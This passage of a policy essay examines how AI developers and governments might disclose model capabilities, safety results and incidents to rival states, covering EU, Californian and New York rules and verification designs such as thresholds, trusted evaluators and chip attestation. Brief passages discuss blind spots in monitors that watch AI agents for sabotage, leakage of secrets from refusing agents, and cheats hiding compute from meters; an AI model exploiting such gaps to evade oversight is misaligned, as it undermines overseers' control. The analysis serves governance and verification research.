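Secrecy is meant to delay rivals, so debates about it often turn to how far behind China is. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated early that year that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in December 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to eight months behind closed ones. This is a different measure from the gap between countries, but the two overlap because China now produces many of the best open-weight models.

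The gap is also wider in some skills than in others. The British and US government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. The German broadcaster DW, by contrast, described China as having gone from as much as five years behind to a few months, though its account covered AI in general and was less precise than benchmark results.

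The eight-month lag reflects current conditions, in which American developers publish system cards, sell access to their models and lose some staff to competitors. It doesn't show how much longer the lag would be if developers stopped publishing system cards and the other two conditions stayed the same. The added delay could be a week or a year, and the gap measured today would be the same in either case.

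Changes over time don't settle how much rivals learn from publications either. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it declined to describe the model's size, training data or method, citing competition and safety, and other American companies also became more guarded. If rivals had mainly been learning methods from publications, the gap between American and Chinese models should have widened afterwards. It did not clearly widen, which is weak evidence against the idea that hiding methods delays rivals much. But too much else changed to isolate the effect. Chinese laboratories began publishing detailed papers that helped one another, and distillation grew, both of which should have narrowed the gap, while American controls cut their supply of advanced chips, which should have widened it.

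The estimates leave out unreleased models, which matters for disclosure. CAISI compared the most capable models that each country had publicly released. It therefore excluded Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced the same month, so the American lead was probably longer than eight months. The comparison also excluded any models that had not been announced, and Chinese companies may be holding back stronger models than the ones they give away.

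If the lag held for Mythos Preview, a Chinese model of similar general ability would arrive around the end of 2026. Defenders have used the interval to repair software, a benefit they owe to Anthropic's decision to restrict the model while announcing it publicly. Most of what rivals are known to have taken so far came through accounts.

Researchers could get better evidence by listing the main advances of the past few years, recording whether the developer published the ability alone, the general approach or the full method, and measuring how long rivals took to match each one. The list would include o1, for which OpenAI published the general approach 130 days before DeepSeek released R1. It would also include DeepSeek's recipe, though the Berkeley group copied that only on a toy problem. Researchers would still need to account for how hard each advance was to match, since developers may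 publish most freely the methods they expect others to find soon.

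## Regulator files or public reports: the rules and the arguments

The European Union, California and New York now each require developers of powerful models to publish some facts about them and send others to officials in confidence. These rules are the best available evidence of what governments consider safe for everyone to read, although the lawmakers had domestic readers in mind. California's law, SB 53, opens with findings on matters such as public trust, accountability and competition, but none about foreign readers.

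### Where the rules draw the line

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Developers of the most capable models can follow the chapter to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

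A company that signs the code must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. The required contents, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, would interest a rival's engineers far more than a system card would. The company must outline the model's architecture, training method and data. It must explain how testers drew out the model's best performance and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also describe the security measures that protect the model and the techniques it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. The code's examples of other relevant information include scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve capabilities and new architectures that use computing power much more efficiently.

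Companies may remove material from this report only if a national security law requires it. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out of the summary anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts more weight on publication. According to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside testers were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people,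 or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

Californian officials receive fairly little information in confidence. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These documents are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States. They must describe what kind of material they redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

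California does not require developers to send the redacted passages to any official, so a developer there mostly chooses between publishing a detail and keeping it to itself. In the EU, the AI Office reads material that the public cannot see. The two systems also define incidents differently. In California, a developer must report a foreign intelligence service's theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. Under the EU code, developers report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July probably fall outside California's definition too, since they happened during tests and Anthropic reported no injuries.

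New York copied most of California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The biggest difference is that New York makes developers report incidents sooner, within 72 hours. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported in September that Hochul was considering additions, including emergency shutdown mechanisms. National Law Review's late-November guide, *New York RAISE Act*, still sets out the duties as amended in March, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

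The federal government has no equivalent. In October 2026, Lee and Hedlin pointed out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that bills to create such a requirement have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leading companies signed in September, commits the companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but it does not oblige them to notify a regulator and sets no reporting deadlines. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for companies to report incidents, but it is not a regulator.

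| Rules | Published | Filed in confidence | Grounds for removing material |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where necessary | Full framework and model report; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | From the public version: safeguards, commercial secrets. From the filed version: national security law |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use; incidents within 15 days | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws |
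| New York RAISE Act | The same documents as in California | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; incidents within 72 hours | Closely modelled on SB 53 |
| White House accord | No reporting duty | No reporting duty | None needed |

California and New York can pass some of what they receive to Washington. California's SB 53 lets state officials send incident reports to the federal government, but they must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and national security. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* describes a similar power for New York's new AI office, DIGIT, over incident reports and risk assessments. The federal government could therefore learn of an accident from state officials, but only if they choose to pass the report on.

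### Why a regulator might hold the details

The main reason to file a detail with a regulator instead of publishing it is that fewer people see it. The EU report's details on training methods and planned techniques would help a competitor find promising ideas faster. A regulator can use the same details to judge whether a developer's next model is likely to be dangerous, which it cannot do from a benchmark score.

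Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. A developer that publishes an embarrassing weakness gives material to journalists, competitors and people who want to sue it. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that companies may hold information back from a government safety institute that shares it too widely, unless the law compels them to disclose it. It is hard to tell how much secrecy increases candour, because outsiders cannot compare filed reports with public ones. Confidentiality hasn't been enough in Washington. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 study for the think tank CNAS, found that voluntary sharing between the laboratories and the federal government already faced hurdles. They expected it to become inadequate as companies came to have more to lose from transparency, and wanted officials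 to prepare a plan for compulsory reporting.

A government that holds the details can also tell a rival that it has read the evidence for a company's claim and found it sound, without handing the evidence over. This matters most for the planned channel between Washington and Beijing. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes that the two governments agree on definitions, routinely share information about risks and incidents, notify each other of accidents and review them afterwards. Neither could do much of this without reports from its own companies. Lee and Hedlin's central argument is that companies in both countries currently fail to supply the information such a channel would need.

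Thurnherr worked out what information a government institute could pass on from what it held. The paper concerns the British and American institutes and their partners in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, so its findings are an upper limit on what they might tell a rival. Thurnherr judged each kind of information by whether it includes a company's secrets and whether a leak could advance capabilities or harm national security.

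By default, institutes can share standards for testing and risk management, testing software, lessons about running an institute and definitions of an AI incident. They should decide case by case about early safety research, forecasts, detailed testing methods and test results for models already on sale. Thurnherr would keep pre-release test results, early access to models and detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies out of the network, though an institute might share them with a trusted ally. Pre-release results are sensitive because a leaked score can direct a competitor to research it would not otherwise have thought promising.

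Even with allies, then, institutes would share mostly definitions and methods. A rival learns little about American capabilities from an agreed definition of an incident, so it also gets little reassurance about them. The agreement would still be useful, because two governments that define an incident differently may draw the wrong conclusions when the other reports nothing. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly suggests that Washington may do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and concentrate on risk management procedures and incident reporting.

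### What can go wrong with a confidential file

A rival state can't check a regulator's file that it isn't allowed to read. If an American agency tells Beijing that a model is safe, Chinese officials have to trust an agency whose government wants American companies to stay ahead. Restricted returns under the Biological Weapons Convention have a similar weakness. Researchers are working on technical methods to prove a claim in a file without revealing the file. Until these methods are ready, a rival can judge a regulator's assurance only by the regulator's reputation.

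A central file is also an attractive target, because the AI Office may hold reports from several leading laboratories that a spy would otherwise have to break into one by one. Governments have lost such files before. In 2015 the American government's personnel office disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people, and officials suspected China. SB 53 reduces the danger by collecting only summaries and by requiring its emergency office to limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know.

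Each additional reader adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose an institute has a 3% chance each year of leaking a given file. If ten institutes hold the file and leak independently, the chance that at least one leaks it in a given year is 26%. This is a reason to keep the number of holders small. But a developer that sells its model in Europe, California and New York already reports to three offices, each with its own staff and computers.

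Regulators may lack the staff to understand what they receive. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of CAISI, the federal testing centre, at $15 million, against nearly $90 million for the UK AI Security Institute. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, so Britain has about 350 times as much money per domestic model. The comparison is crude, since the British institute also tests American and Chinese models, but it shows how thinly CAISI's money is spread. New York's office announced its first full-time hire in September, three months before the law was due to take effect, though staff elsewhere in its parent department were already working on it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new $55 million centre at Binghamton University will help review companies' frameworks.

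China's government has broad authority over its companies but has trouble using it to evaluate models. According to Lee and Hedlin, several ministries and agencies share oversight, some lack technical skill, and many of the most experienced evaluators work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models. Beijing would therefore struggle to vouch for Chinese laboratories. If both governments relied on confidential files, each would be passing on assurances it was poorly equipped to check.

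Companies can also hide more than they need to. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 of the AI Act, which protects confidential information, favours companies. Regulators may disclose information only where this is "strictly necessary", but a company can claim a trade secret with very little proof. Margoni and King (2026) read the act more favourably. They say it sends sensitive information to narrower audiences, makes information needed for accountability public, and limits secrecy claims where the public interest requires disclosure. Both readings could be right if the act's principle is sound but its enforcement is weak. California requires companies to explain each redaction, which is a modest safeguard against unjustified secrecy claims, although a foreign reader might find a redaction labelled "national security" more alarming than the missing text.

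### Why publication can make claims more believable

Publication allows people with no stake in a company to look for its mistakes. Computer security specialists have long relied on this. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) traces the idea to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtained its full design. The paper accepts that hiding a design makes an attacker's work harder, but argues against relying on secrecy because designers may overestimate their protection and nobody outside can warn them about flaws. An attacker may find a flaw even if nobody has published it.

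Even so, security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first, and tell the public only after the maker has had time to repair it. The paper also cites security expert Bruce Schneier's caution that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix problems promptly.

The argument applies best to the parts of an AI developer's security that resemble a well-designed cipher, such as the encryption of saved models, where the secret lies in the key. It applies less well to a system that watches an AI agent for signs of sabotage, because the designers may be unable to remove its blind spots quickly. But a monitor that works only while nobody understands it is weak, and outside critics might be the first to point that out.

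Irregular, an outside tester, reached a more cautious verdict on Astra than the one OpenAI published. A foreign government that reads both can form a better estimate than it could from either alone. However, Irregular was able to test the model because OpenAI gave it access. A reader with only a system card can notice contradictions and missing tests but cannot repeat the experiments.

### Cheap talk and costly statements

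Publication also matters for honesty. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, whether or not it is true. A rival has good reason to ignore such a message from a developer that wants to keep the rival calm. The message becomes informative if the developer would lose a lot by lying, because a developer with something to hide is then less likely to send it.

Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer is hiding a dangerous model, and the developer publishes a denial. An honest developer would always publish one. If 90% of dishonest developers would also publish one, the rival's estimate should fall only to 37.5%. If the fear of exposure left only 20% of them willing to lie, the same denial should lower the estimate to about 12%. The wording is identical in both cases, so the rival has to judge how likely it is that someone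 would expose a lie, and how much that would hurt the developer.

Legal penalties give companies some further reason not to lie. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. In New York, the attorney general can sue large developers over false statements. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, which carries the governor's announcement. The higher penalty is 0.6% of the minimum annual revenue that makes a company a large developer. That fine would not stop a company that expected to gain much from a lie. If the public learned of the lie, the company would risk losing customers, investors and a government's trust, which would hurt it far more than the fine.

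A false statement about a model on the market is likely to be exposed, because customers and foreign laboratories can try the model. Exposure is much less likely if only the company's staff use the model, unless an employee speaks out or an outside evaluator works inside the company. Judging by the race models, news about unreleased models would do the most to keep rivals at a common pace, but it is also the easiest to fake.

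A claim has to be specific before anyone can prove it false. No later discovery could disprove "We take security seriously", but one could disprove a count of successful attacks under stated conditions. But specific claims are also the ones that leak capability information. A law that punishes false statements may push companies towards vague language, which protects them from lawsuits but is no use to a worried foreign reader.

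A filed report can also be risky to fake, since a regulator may have powers to demand evidence that the public lacks. SB 53 bans false statements whether or not they are published. Publication gives more people a chance to catch a lie. A regulator has fewer people checking, and it can see more than the public only if it is competent and adequately staffed.

Publishing also gives every government the same text on the same day. If American officials shared test results only with allies, China could suspect that the allies had heard something worse. A public report does not end that suspicion, because governments also exchange secrets. But Beijing can at least quote the report to Washington. Liu Chong's request that American companies disclose risks but not parameters is compatible with this approach. The drawback is that criminals can read public reports too.

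A public report of a dangerous capability can frighten a rival state, as the Chinese reaction to Mythos suggested. A confidential report to a regulator is less likely to reach the rival, but if news of the capability leaks, the rival also gets evidence that the developer's government concealed it, which may make its reaction worse.

### Publishing safety work and withholding capabilities

Some writers would divide the information by subject instead of by audience. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. Bostrom expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good. In the longer run, he thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably beneficial, but openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten competition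 around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer that accepted a delay or weaker performance for safety would then be more likely to lose.

This agrees with the race models, in which close rivals cut the most corners. Openness about goals is harder to assess between rival states. A government that fears an attack would want to know what the other side intends to do with its AI, but a statement of intentions is easy to fake, and the government could test it only by waiting.

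*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar distinction to propose that states publish the code, training procedures and tests they use for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend, while keeping control of capabilities. It argues that an alignment method protects a country against losing control of its own AI but gives it no advantage over another country, so publishing the method would make every country safer while giving up almost no strategic advantage. The post compares this to giving up one second of lead time to move the doomsday clock back ten minutes.

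The post concedes that alignment and capability work overlap, as they did in reinforcement learning from human feedback, but treats the overlap as a matter of degree. Tests, monitoring systems, tools for interpreting models and the results of simulated attacks would lie near the alignment end of the scale. For mixed methods, a state could remove the parts that raise capability, or accept a small loss where that was impossible. An independent authority would decide what counts as alignment.

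These concessions weaken the claim that publication has no drawbacks. They also make the authority's job very difficult, because the boundary moves. Bucknall and colleagues put tests of cyberattack skill, and methods for drawing out a model's best performance, among the riskier things to share, whereas the post proposes publishing tests and training procedures by default. A safer version would start with tools with narrow uses, such as monitors and methods for checking that a model has not hidden something from its testers.

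The other problem is how rivals respond to better safety. Adding a safety technique by hand to the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrates it. In that model, the two states with capabilities of 2.0 and 2.5, an enmity of 0.9 and no luck face a 44% risk of disaster when each knows the other's strength. In this example, the leader publishes a technique that prevents a fifth of the disasters that would otherwise happen, and both states use it.

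If neither state changed its precautions, the risk would fall to 36%. But taking fewer precautions is now less dangerous, so the laggard is more willing to do it, and the leader has to do the same to stay ahead. In the new equilibrium, the leader's safety level drops from 0.56 to 0.50 and the risk is 40%. If the technique also raises the laggard's capability by 0.1, the risk is 48%, higher than if the leader had published nothing.

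| What the leader publishes | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% |
| The technique, if precautions stay the same | 36% |
| The technique, after both states adjust | 40% |
| The technique, if it also raises the laggard's capability by 0.1 | 48% |

This is a harsh test because the better performer always wins and the states are close. With a wide gap, or more luck in the race, both states would be careful anyway and there would be less to lose. Still, the example shows that a technique can benefit each user and do harm when its side effects shrink the gap. A developer deciding whether to publish a method should therefore ask how much it improves performance as well as safety.

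The proposal also relies on democratic institutions to overcome expected resistance from state agencies, through freedom of information laws, inspectors and legislative oversight. Those institutions could compel an American programme but not a Chinese one, so American methods might become public while Chinese ones do not. That could still be worthwhile if the main danger is an accident in a Chinese laboratory, because the laboratory would have access to the American methods, but it would do little to show Washington whether the laboratory was using them.

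### Sorting the six kinds of content

The two cases conflict less than they seem to once the information is sorted into the six kinds described at the start. They agree most clearly on training methods. The advocate of public alignment would keep capability work under control, Bostrom worried about openness in science, and a regulator would treat a training recipe as a trade secret. The remaining question is whether officials need the recipe at all. The EU has a good reason to ask, because it wants early warning of methods that could change the risks. But an outline of an efficient new architecture may be the most valuable page in the AI Office's files, so officials could request it only when they have a specific use for it.

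For most readers, neither public safety reports nor those filed with regulators need to include details of sites and chips. SB 53 does not require them, and an official checking biological safeguards does not need to know where the buildings are. Governments might want to exchange such data under a treaty, where each receives something in return.

It is harder to decide whether the existence of a capability should be disclosed publicly or only to a regulator. Once a model is on sale, keeping its capabilities secret protects very little. Before release, announcing a capability can guide a competitor, so Thurnherr would keep early test results within a small circle. The opposing argument is that the news often leaks anyway, as it did with Mythos, and that a rival who fears hidden models needs to be told about them. Californian law leans towards secrecy, since developers submit summaries of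 the risks from internal use to the state in confidence. Anthropic disclosed more than that in August, when it publicly described two unreleased models. A plausible compromise is to tell the regulator at once and the public soon afterwards, when the developer has had time to secure the model.

Supporters of public reports and supporters of regulator files can both accept publishing the results of capability tests, with enough explanation to interpret them. They disagree about publishing the instructions for repeating a test, which outside experts need to judge a low score. A regulator could instead read the instructions and report whether the testing was a serious effort, but this would satisfy the experts only if they trusted the regulator's staff. The case for filing with a regulator is stronger in chemistry and biology, where a detailed test can resemble a guide to making a weapon. Tests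 for bias or false statements can be published in full.

Kerckhoffs's rule is a fairly good guide to which safeguards a developer can publish. If a safeguard still works when an enemy knows about it, most of the arguments for filing it only with the regulator disappear. The developer should file weaknesses it has not yet repaired, and publish them after the repair. Weaknesses that nobody knows how to repair are harder to handle. Publishing them would help attackers, but keeping them secret for years would let a company sell a model on assurances that its own regulator knew were shaky. The regulator could at least disclose that a serious weakness remains, and limit what the developer may do with the model until someone fixes it.

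Timing matters most for incident reports. The case for private filing and the case for publication both support an immediate private report, followed by a public account once the developer has closed the hole. The laws provide for the private report but for little public follow-up. From 2027, California's emergency office will publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, and New York's office will also summarise the reports it receives once a year. If an American model breaks into a foreign hospital or ministry, that country's government cannot wait a year, and an anonymous summary would not tell it whether the intrusion was an accident. It needs a prompt warning from the American government, which may not know about the incident if the developer had no federal duty to report it.

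## Designing disclosures that reassure without passing on know-how

Confidential files keep know-how from a rival state but give it nothing to check, while public reports let it check more but also reveal more that it could use. Several designs aim to supply the evidence without the know-how, and Daley sets a test for them that he calls filterability. Monitors must be able to separate the claim about compliance from the secrets around it, and the inspected side must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. A promise by monitors to ignore anything else they see would fail this test.

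Daley gives the example of an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set amount of computing before it starts. Neither side has to stop training, so each gains only a warning. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed office would compare them with inventories of chips. Even these records could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, how quickly a country can gather computing power, and how reliable its data centres are.

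Here the pattern Daley saw in the test-ban dispute becomes a feedback loop. A government that fears such inferences shares less, its rival has doubts and demands more access, and the demands renew the fear of spying. The government supplying the data also has to assume its rival will learn as much as possible from it, since the rival can store the data and analyse it again years later with better tools.

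Vaynman described part of this problem in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). When inspectors have to enter a site, a better instrument may collect more secrets along with more evidence. In the worked example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, suppose a new tool doubles what each inspection detects and quadruples what it gives away. The value lost per unit of detection, $g$, then doubles. If $g$ rises from 1 to 2, a deal that worked comfortably only just works.

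In Vaynman's view, demonstrable control over the information collected helps. A host can decide where an inspector walks and confiscate the inspector's notes, but cannot stop the inspector from looking around or find out what the inspector remembers. With a mounted camera, the host can fix the resolution and the line of sight. The state supplying an instrument also has to prove what the instrument does, which may mean revealing its own technology, so old and familiar tools have an advantage. Vaynman expected small satellites to make agreements more likely. AI analysis was expected to make them less likely, because states keep their algorithms secret and cannot be sure what the algorithms will find in the data.

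### Thresholds, bands and delays

The simplest design is to publish less precise results. A developer can state that a model has crossed an agreed threshold, or that its score falls in a certain band, without giving the score.

Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks. He treats it as a demonstration of method, not as proof that filtering would work for a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state. A foreign intelligence service can repeat its questions, choose ones whose answers fit together, and combine those answers with satellite images, job advertisements and supply-chain records. Safeguards inside an agreement don't limit what it learns from those other sources.

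Measuring leakage requires a definition of how much a vague statement gives away. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), a test of whether language models keep personal facts as vague as they should, counts the possibilities that remain after a statement. Applied to a test with $N$ equally likely scores, a statement that leaves $n$ of them gives away the share

$$\gamma=\frac{\log(N/n)}{\log N}$$

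Sandbox Bench, the set of 22 break-in exercises in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, has 23 possible scores. Disclosing "at least 8" leaves 15 of them possible and reveals 14% of the information in the exact score, measured in bits. Disclosing "between 8 and 14" leaves seven possible and reveals 38%.

The measure assumes that the reader had no expectations, but an analyst will have some. Suppose the analyst thought there was a 5% chance of eight or more successes. The statement "at least 8" then carries 4.3 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. That is nearly as much as the 4.5 bits the exact score would carry for a reader who thought all 23 results equally likely. A rival can therefore learn a lot from a vague statement if it is surprising, and surprising disclosures are also the most likely to alarm a rival.

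Threshold disclosures can also reveal too much if the questions are repeated. Five well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one score among 23, so a rival that could keep proposing new thresholds would soon learn the exact score. The two sides would need to agree on a few thresholds in advance and not change them. They would also need some reason to believe each other's answers, since a threshold statement is as easy to fake as a score.

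Omissions can also reveal information. *Compact and Selective Disclosure for Verifiable Credentials* (2025) deals with digital identity documents, whose owners may want to prove one fact and hide the rest. Someone checking a document who sees many hidden entries may speculate about why, so the paper's scheme conceals even the number of hidden entries. California, by contrast, requires developers to describe and justify their redactions, which gives a foreign analyst a list of subjects to investigate.

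Delaying disclosure works for information that quickly loses its value, such as the names of products with unrepaired flaws. It does little to protect a training insight, which stays useful for years. Delay also defeats the purpose of reporting unreleased models, which is to let rivals see each other's progress in time to hold to a common pace.

Aggregated figures, such as one total for several companies, hide the differences between them, but anyone who knows all but one of the figures can find the last by subtraction. If a government publishes the combined computing used by its three largest developers, and two have told investors their own figures, anyone with those figures can calculate the third's. Cryptography helps with the separate problem of proving that the total is honest. The training proofs in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) can release coarse counts of sensitive data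 from sealed records without showing which examples a developer used.

### A verdict from a trusted evaluator

An evaluator that both governments trust could examine a model in detail and release only a pass or fail verdict, which would give a rival little help in building its own. The evaluator could also judge whether the testers made a serious effort, which published scores don't show. Washington and Beijing have no such evaluator. Daley suggests a jointly trusted panel that would keep its methods private but release its conclusions with their range of uncertainty.

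Technology can reduce how much the two sides need to trust the evaluator. In confidential computing, a chip encrypts a program's memory while the program runs and signs a statement of which software it loaded. In principle, this hides the test questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing organisation, used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The computing overhead was estimated at under 5%, based on Nvidia's measurements, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

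The pilot fell short of its design in ways that would matter much more between rivals. Google could not move the model entirely onto open-source software, so AVERI could not inspect all the code. Google's own services also signed and verified the statement about what had run. AVERI accepted this arrangement, but a Chinese ministry probably wouldn't, and an American agency probably wouldn't accept the equivalent from Alibaba.

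An AI system could suit the evaluator's job because the two sides could delete it after it delivered its verdict. It should probably give only a fixed form of answer, since a written explanation of the verdict could leak secrets. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) shows that when a language model holds a secret and correctly refuses to reveal it, its harmless answers still carry some information about the secret. An attacker trained for the study recovered full Social Security numbers from agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

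Outside experts will want the record of what the model did during a test, as well as a verdict. The method in *RedAct* (2026) rewrites this kind of record so that readers cannot extract the skill, and releases it only if the final answer is unchanged. That could work for a mathematics test, but in a hacking test the final answer may be a working attack, which is the part the developer most needs to hide.

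If a checking method revealed nothing except whether a claim is true, refusing it would look suspicious. The LessWrong post *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* makes this argument about machines whose design is open and which both sides have audited. The argument depends heavily on those conditions, because a government that doubts the machine may refuse it even when its claim is true. The United States treated Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a confession, although Iraq had another reason to fear them.

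### Information barriers

Nuclear weapons scientists faced a similar problem in checking warheads. A measurement good enough to confirm that an object is a real warhead could also reveal its design to the inspector. An information barrier is equipment that takes the measurement but passes on only what the inspector needs, for example with a green or red light. The inspectors have to be sure that the host hasn't rigged the equipment, and the host has to be sure that the equipment isn't storing the measurement.

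Inspections under the INF Treaty used narrow measurements of this kind. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, inspectors had the X-ray scanner at the factory gate and radiation detectors that distinguished missile types by their neutron signatures.

Alexander Glaser of Princeton wanted a test in which the secret never reached the equipment. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, he got the idea when the computer scientist David Dobkin told him about zero-knowledge proofs at a faculty lunch. Inspectors beam neutrons through a reference warhead and through the object they want to check, and detectors behind each one count the neutrons that come through. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with the "negative" of the expected count.

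Suppose, for example, that 1,000 neutrons pass through a thick part of a genuine warhead and 4,000 through a thin part. The host loads 4,000 counts into the detector behind the thick part and 1,000 into the one behind the thin part. After the test, these and all the other detectors show about 5,000, so the inspector sees a uniform picture. If someone has removed material from the object, more neutrons pass through and the picture is no longer uniform. The inspector chooses at random which set of loaded detectors goes behind which object, so a host who loaded one set falsely has an even chance of being caught each time.

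Random variation alone could also reveal the warhead's shape to an inspector. Neutron counts vary by roughly their square root, so if the loaded counts were fixed, repeated readings would vary by about 32 behind the thick part and about 63 behind the thin part. The host therefore has to vary the loaded counts in the same random way, so that every reading varies by about 71.

In a 2014 paper quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, Glaser and his colleagues calculated that a test comparing a warhead with a reference warhead could detect missing material while revealing "zero information". The test proves only that the two match, so inspectors still need a reason to believe that the reference warhead is genuine. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a protocol that would also cover the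 nonstrategic warheads that earlier treaties left out.

Checking that two copies match is easier for AI models than for warheads, because a computer can reduce a model to a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the model. An evaluator can test one copy, and anyone with access to the copy on sale can later confirm that it has the same hash. Finding an equivalent of the neutron signature is harder, because researchers still have no conclusive way to tell in advance what a model will do.

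### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, a chip uses a built-in key to sign a record of its work. Records from a whole data centre could show that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing the data or the method, though they would still reveal the work's timing and scale. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues rate features built into chips as giving the most insight into how the chips are used, but they also find unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including untrusted suppliers. China and the United States would each have to trust records signed by chips designed in the other country.

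The alternative is to monitor the chips from outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash and timestamp for all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The inspectors would hold only the hashes. If they challenged the operator, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the hashes.

Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared work. AI systems often give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, which a cheating operator could use to explain away a mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that modern software for running models is deterministic if the checker knows the factors that affect the result. Once the operator reports those factors, the check becomes pass or fail. But someone must hold the model and data during the rerun.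 *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* relies on repeated recalculation and physical monitoring of the testing environment until zero-knowledge proofs become practical. A working-paper version would also have developers deposit sealed fingerprints of every saved version of a model, without handing over the models themselves.

Hidden work is hard to limit with power meters, though they look like the least intrusive option. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that a cheat can choose number formats and data that do more hidden work for the same energy, which a meter cannot detect. Inspectors can narrow the range of possible hidden work by rerunning the declared work on their own machines, but only if they can read the data it used, which operators would want to keep secret.

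A more detailed electrical signal raises a similar difficulty. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested whether the current drawn by a chip matched its declared work. The check succeeded when its reference library contained every declared type of work. When one was missing, the monitor either raised false alarms or failed to detect mismatches, depending on its alarm level. It also could not distinguish hidden training from honest training or from work unrelated to AI. An agreement could require operators to declare every type of work and treat anything unfamiliar as a violation, but operators would then have to disclose much more about their operations. Daley's feedback loop can therefore arise even with a single sensor.

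### Zero-knowledge proofs

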